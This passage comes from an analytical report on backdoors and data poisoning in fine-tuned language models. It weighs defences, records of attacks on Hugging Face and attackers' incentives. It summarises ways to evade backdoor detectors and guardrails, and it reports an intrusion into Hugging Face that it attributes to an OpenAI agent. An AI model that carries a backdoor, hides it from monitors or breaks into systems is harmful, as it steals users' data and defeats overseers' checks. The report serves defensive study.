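A team that suspects a backdoor might try to remove it with further training. In the earlier experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data sometimes weakened a backdoor and sometimes left it almost intact. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary safety training, but notes that methods designed to remove backdoors can help. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider methods that retrain the model too expensive to use at scale, partly because they often need adjusting for each model. A team that doesn't know the trigger also has no easy way to tell whether removal worked.

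Other defences monitor the model while it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that these guardrails need neither the weights nor the training data, unlike most methods for finding backdoors. This makes them practical for a small team, but there is little evidence for some of them. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a detector as ready for production based on 92.5% accuracy and no false positives. The test used one backdoored model, and the paper leaves larger trials on other models and backdoors to future work.

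Guardrails can also fail against an attacker who plans for them. One experiment in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* used agents with a backdoor that sent stored user information to an outside server, which returned text prompting the agents to gather more. The researchers adapted this text to pass filters built on two common guardrail products, and 81% to 87% of it got through.

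The attack worked only because the agent could read stored information and contact an outside address. An ordinary system administrator could block that contact by restricting the agent to a list of approved addresses. This would prevent the theft whatever the trigger was, but it would not remove or reveal the backdoor. The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance similarly recommends access restrictions and human oversight, since a team can change these faster than it can retrain a model.

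### Who could run these checks

| Defence | What a team needs | Who could run it for many teams | Tests against an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | No machine-learning knowledge | Registries and tuning services | Signatures are designed for this, but don't cover earlier poisoning |
| SCOUT | Ability to run and adjust a tuning job | Tuning services | Left to future work |
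| Rewriting | The same, plus a trusted rewriting model and harmless examples | Tuning services | Known attacks only |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights, suitable hardware and someone to test candidates | Registries and tuning services | None in Microsoft's summary |
| Model diffing | Both models and someone to interpret word lists | Registries and tuning services | Yes, and no method resisted both evasions |
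| Imitating the suspect model | A short tuning run and someone to read the results | Registries and tuning services | Yes, one attack, which failed |

The only defences that require no expertise are the signature check and precautions that don't involve the model's internals, such as choosing an official release and limiting what the model can access. The others mostly require skills that non-expert organisations lack. Because many of these organisations download the same models, it makes more sense for a registry to scan each model once than for every organisation to try to scan it.

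Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for public repositories. At a 5% false-alarm rate, scanning 2 million models would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Scanning only the 2,875 models that account for about half of Hugging Face's downloads would produce about 144, which a small staff could investigate. Some of the work for model diffing is also easy to share, because the lens needs fitting only once per base model, and people have already published lenses for popular ones.

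Microsoft already scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue for malicious code, though such a scan wouldn't find a backdoor learned in training. F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warns against treating a repository's scan as a guarantee even against malicious files.

A registry can't check data that organisations keep private, but a hosted tuning service holds the customer's examples, along with the base model and the tuned model. It could filter the examples and compare the two models without asking the customer to do anything. It would still need the customer's help to interpret an unusual pattern, as in the example of the insurer and the garage.

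Central scanning also gives attackers a fixed target. If the scanner is public, an attacker can run it privately and keep changing a model until it passes. Petrowitsch and colleagues show that this might take little effort. When they trained a backdoored model to avoid whale-related words on ordinary prompts, a method that compares its outputs with another model's ranked the best whale-related word 8,582nd instead of first. Comparing the models' parameters still worked. When they instead rearranged and rescaled the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, the parameter comparison ranked the word 101st instead of first, but the output comparison still worked.

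They recommend using both kinds of comparison but did not test an attacker who combines the two tricks. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its internal signals close to the clean model's. The attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, but did not know which prompts the defender would use. A registry could also keep its prompts secret.

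No single check protects against every way of attacking a model. In tests by Li and colleagues, a defence designed for one stage of tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, and the results also depended on the model.

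## Records of real attacks

The argument's fifth premise is that attackers have reason to try. Recorded attacks would be the most direct evidence for it, but many of the incidents cited did not involve training a model. Companies and journalists have documented malicious code in model files, impostor accounts, and websites that may exist to influence AI models. Their reports do not include a confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a model that a non-expert organisation had fine-tuned and deployed. These records are incomplete, so such a case may have been reported elsewhere.

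### Malicious code in model files

Many of the published counts come from JFrog, a company that sells software-security tools. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), an Ars Technica article, reports that JFrog found roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions when someone loaded them. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept uploaded by researchers or curious users, and JFrog considered ten "truly malicious". The company's post, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, uses "backdoor" for code that compromises the user's computer, rather than for behaviour a model has learned.

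More recently, JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reported that the company identified 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025. They contained code that could steal passwords, run system commands or give an attacker remote control. The report also counted 1.4 million new models on the site that year. If all 495 were new, about one in 2,800 new models was malicious. Verma and Patel attribute to JFrog a count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, without giving a date.

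The two counts behind the rise from ten malicious models to 495 aren't comparable. JFrog announced in March 2025 that it was scanning every model on Hugging Face, and 2025 was the first year its annual report tracked the site. More scanning would find more malware even if attackers had uploaded no more than before.

JFrog's growth figures for 2024 are also inconsistent. In one version of a press release, JFrog (2025) reported a 6.5-fold increase in malicious models; in another, it reported a fivefold increase. The company estimated that the number of new models roughly quadrupled that year, so the malicious share would have risen by about 63% on the first figure and 25% on the second. Malicious uploads probably did become more common, but much of the increase could reflect the growth of the site.

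Counts of flagged files are even less reliable. JFrog (2025) examined the models that scanners had marked "unsafe" because of code in their pickle files, which can run programs when loaded. More than 96% were false alarms. Scanners had also marked more than 28,000 models "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. They missed real threats too, such as a model marked safe that fetched a second, malicious model when loaded.

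JFrog had a reason to emphasise these false alarms, because it was promoting a scanner that it said would remove most of them. But Hugging Face also says in *Third-party scanner* that code inside model weights is not always malicious. It can also be hard to say what counts as an attack. JFrog attributes clear malicious intent to one model that only opens the Windows calculator, which researchers often do to show they can run code on a computer.

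Protect AI, another security company, scanned more than 400,000 model files from Hugging Face and concluded that the site's checks could give users a false sense of security. Its tool, like JFrog's, looks for malicious code. JFrog also checks for some backdoors built into a model's structure. These scans reveal little about backdoors learned in training, because a scan for malicious code can't find them.

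Writers often cite malware as evidence for the threat of backdoors trained into models. Synacktiv, a security company, warns that a downloaded model could be a sleeper agent activated by a trigger, and calls this "not far-fetched". The real attack it cites used a manipulated pickle file to give an attacker remote access to the computer that loaded it. This is good evidence that criminals upload harmful files to model sites, but not that they train backdoors.

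### Impostors and stolen access

In April 2026 OpenAI published a model called Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. Within weeks, somebody copied its description to another account and added a program that stole information from users' computers. The copy was the top trending model on the site about 18 hours after it appeared, with around 244,000 recorded downloads. The security company HiddenLayer identified the malware on 7 May, and Hugging Face disabled the copy. Automated requests can inflate download counts, so the number of people who ran the program may be much lower.

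This case suggests that an impostor can attract a large audience very quickly, which supports one part of the argument. But the attacker gave that audience ordinary malware when they could have given it a backdoored model.

An earlier impostor did distribute a model with altered parameters, but as a demonstration. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described in *PoisonGPT* how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". It named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise usually behaved normally, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Standard benchmarks did not detect the change.

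The model's page warned that the model did not come from the real EleutherAI and was only for research. Huynh worked at Mithril Security, a company with an interest in securing the AI supply chain. He later told a reporter, in an article also held by the AI Incident Database, that the model was "mostly an educational example with little impact". PoisonGPT is evidence that someone could publish a subtly altered model under a misleading name, but it was not a criminal attack and did not depend on anyone's fine-tuning. Because an incident database includes cases like this, its entries need to be read before they are counted as attacks.

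Verma and Patel also list a 2023 case from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. They describe an attack on container registries, which are online stores for packaged software, that spread backdoored models through trusted channels. This sounds close to the missing case of an organisation deploying a poisoned model, but their short description doesn't have enough detail to confirm it. They name no victim, attacker or planted behaviour, and don't make clear whether this was a criminal attack or a research exercise.

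An attacker could also take over a real publisher's account. JFrog scanned public software files in 2025 and found 524 Hugging Face access tokens, which work much like passwords. Of these, 454 were still active. Such a token can give access to an organisation's private models and datasets, and possibly permission to change them. Leaked tokens give attackers an opportunity, but they don't show that anyone has used one to poison a model.

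### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 intruders reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, attributes the break-in to OpenAI's models. Anyone who downloads from the site mainly needs to know whether the intruders altered any models or datasets.

Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company had also found its published software packages clean, but was still investigating whether the break-in had affected customers' data. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later finding that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity challenges. Hugging Face found that no other customer-facing models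 or datasets were affected.

These findings are evidence against the idea that the break-in spread poisoned models. But as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, finding no unauthorised package does not establish that the intruders lacked permission to publish one. A publisher's signature would expose a file altered on the site if the publisher kept the signing key elsewhere.

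The break-in began with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the software processing it and ran code on Hugging Face's servers. This was not data poisoning, because the dataset did not change what any model learned.

### Text published to influence models

Some attackers may try to influence models by publishing large amounts of text and waiting for developers to collect it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish articles in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots often repeated false claims from the network. Other researchers asked different questions and found this much less often, and they thought it happened mainly on subjects that few reliable sources covered.

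Both findings could be right, because a chatbot is more likely to repeat a particular false claim in response to questions written around it than in response to the questions people usually ask. Even frequent repetition would not show that the network had poisoned a model's training, since a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article published that morning without any change to its parameters. To tell whether training was the cause, researchers would have to turn off web search and, ideally, compare models trained with and without the network's text.

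The evidence for another suspected case is weaker. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* suggests that somebody built a site full of invented news stories partly to poison language models. The theory draws on the site's focus on subjects of interest to China, such as Taiwan, and the lack of an obvious motive for some stories. An odd choice of stories is weak evidence of the builder's intentions and even weaker evidence that a model learned from the text.

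Text of this kind would reach expert and non-expert organisations alike through the base model, so neither case has much to do with fine-tuning by non-experts.

### Attackers' incentives and alternatives

The demonstrations described earlier suggest that training a backdoor can be cheap, so cost probably doesn't stop most attackers. Profiting from the backdoor is harder, because someone who publishes a poisoned dataset usually doesn't know who will fine-tune on it, what the tuned model will do, or how to get the trigger into its input.

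An attacker who poisons a dataset has to get through more steps than one who distributes malware, and any of those steps can fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people download a poisoned dataset, 200 of them tune a model on it, and the backdoor works in 120 of the models. Only 12 of those models handle money or secrets, and the attacker can get the trigger to three of them but still has to find out which three. If 1,000 people instead downloaded a model file containing malware and 200 opened it, the malware could run on up to 200 computers and immediately send the attacker what it found.

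An attacker can avoid some of this uncertainty by targeting one organisation, but then needs access to its data.

| Method | Cost to the attacker | Control over who is affected | Likely payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package or model file | Low, if people install it | Little, but the program can report where it is running | Immediate theft or control of a computer |
| Prompt injection | Low, if the attacker can reach the model's input | High for a known application, lower for text on a public page | Immediate, but limited by what the model may do |
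| Poisoned public dataset or model | Low to make, harder to get people to use | Little, and the victims are often unknown | Delayed and uncertain |
| Poisoned data at one organisation | High for an outsider, lower for an insider | High | Possibly large, if the model makes valuable decisions |

An outsider who can alter a firm's training records can probably also copy them, or lock them and demand a ransom. Either could pay sooner than poisoning the records and waiting for the firm to fine-tune a model on them. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants lasting influence over particular decisions, such as a garage owner who wants an insurer to approve inflated claims. It could also suit a government willing to wait years for access to a valuable target.

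Insiders can damage training data without breaking into a system. In the sabotaged labelling reported to Grosse and colleagues, workers had access to the data and a reason to damage it, and they needed no knowledge of triggers or gradients. This is the clearest report of deliberate training-data damage at an ordinary organisation among the evidence considered so far, but it was not a hidden backdoor.

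There is much more evidence that criminals profit from malicious software packages. JFrog counted 171,592 malicious packages in 2025 on npm, a site from which programmers download JavaScript code, up from 31,132 the year before. That is about 350 times the number of malicious models it found on Hugging Face. Nearly half of the packages came from a single campaign and did no direct harm to users. Without those roughly 80,000 packages, JFrog still found about 185 times as many malicious packages as malicious models.

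Small campaigns did most of the damage. Attackers who compromised 25 npm packages got more than 2.5 million downloads, and another group used eight packages to leak 83,000 secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The second attack relied on a badly configured publishing process, not a new technical discovery. Only 40% of respondents to JFrog's survey used tools to detect malicious packages, about the same as a year earlier. Attackers therefore have little reason to switch to a slower method.

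In early 2026 JFrog identified 969 malicious "skills", add-ons that extend what an AI agent can do. This is evidence that attackers have reason to target AI users through downloads, but it is much weaker evidence that they have reason to poison training data.

Backdoors in a model's parameters could become more attractive to attackers if more people switch to Safetensors, which makes it harder to hide malware in model files. A backdoored agent with access to passwords and the internet can also send the passwords out itself. If its trigger is a date or an ordinary working situation, the attacker doesn't need to know the victim or send anything to the model. That would remove most of the later steps in the invented example. The small number of attacks known today is therefore a poor guide to how attractive agents will be as targets for poisoning.

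A propagandist also doesn't need to find valuable victims, since propaganda can work on anyone who reads the model's answers. They don't need a trigger or a way to collect money either. But they would rather influence a popular base model or chatbot than a small firm's tuned model, which few people use.

### How far missing cases count as evidence

A lack of confirmed backdoors could mean that there are few of them, or that people rarely find and report them. The two explanations can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose *K* organisations have deployed a model with a learned backdoor, and each case independently has a chance *r* of becoming a confirmed public report. Then

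chance that no case becomes public = (1 − r)^K

The table's first column gives three possible values of *r*. The last column gives the largest number of hidden cases for which there would still be at least a 5% chance of none being reported.

| Chance that a case becomes public | Chance of silence with 10 cases | Chance of silence with 100 cases | Largest number that fits the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
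| 10% | 35% | Below 0.01% | 28 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 2,994 |

If one in ten cases became public, a lack of reports would be strong evidence that there were fewer than 100 poisoned models. If only one in a thousand did, it would be very weak evidence. Nobody has measured this fraction, *r*, but it depends on whether someone notices the strange behaviour, whether an investigator then traces it to a backdoor, and whether the organisation publishes the finding. As another invented example, if the chances of these three steps were 20%, 10% and 25%, *r* would be 0.5%.

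*r* is probably low. Someone who sees a model approve a bad claim or write insecure code will likely blame an ordinary mistake. To confirm a backdoor, an investigator has to find the trigger, show that the behaviour depends on it, and rule out accidental damage from tuning. Few small organisations could do this. Even one that succeeded might have no legal duty to publish the result, and might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment.

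Other considerations raise *r*. An attacker who uses a backdoor for profit leaves evidence, such as missing money, stolen credentials or a series of suspicious approvals, and repeated use makes discovery more likely. Security companies also have a strong commercial reason to publicise the first convincing case, as they already publicise harmless demonstrations. The lack of convincing reports is therefore stronger evidence against frequent, profitable attacks than against a few backdoors that nobody has used yet.

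The formula assumes that cases come to light independently, which would be wrong if many organisations shared one poisoned source. If 500 teams fine-tuned models on the same poisoned dataset, one discovery could expose all 500 cases, but without it they could all stay hidden. A lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of attack than the table suggests.

Showing that incidents are rising requires comparable counts from at least two periods. For malicious code in model files, the available counts suggest an increase but don't measure it well, because the scanning also changed. There is no established count of learned backdoors in models tuned by non-expert organisations. The lack of known cases doesn't rule out such attacks, but the growing number of malicious files is not evidence that these attacks are becoming more common.
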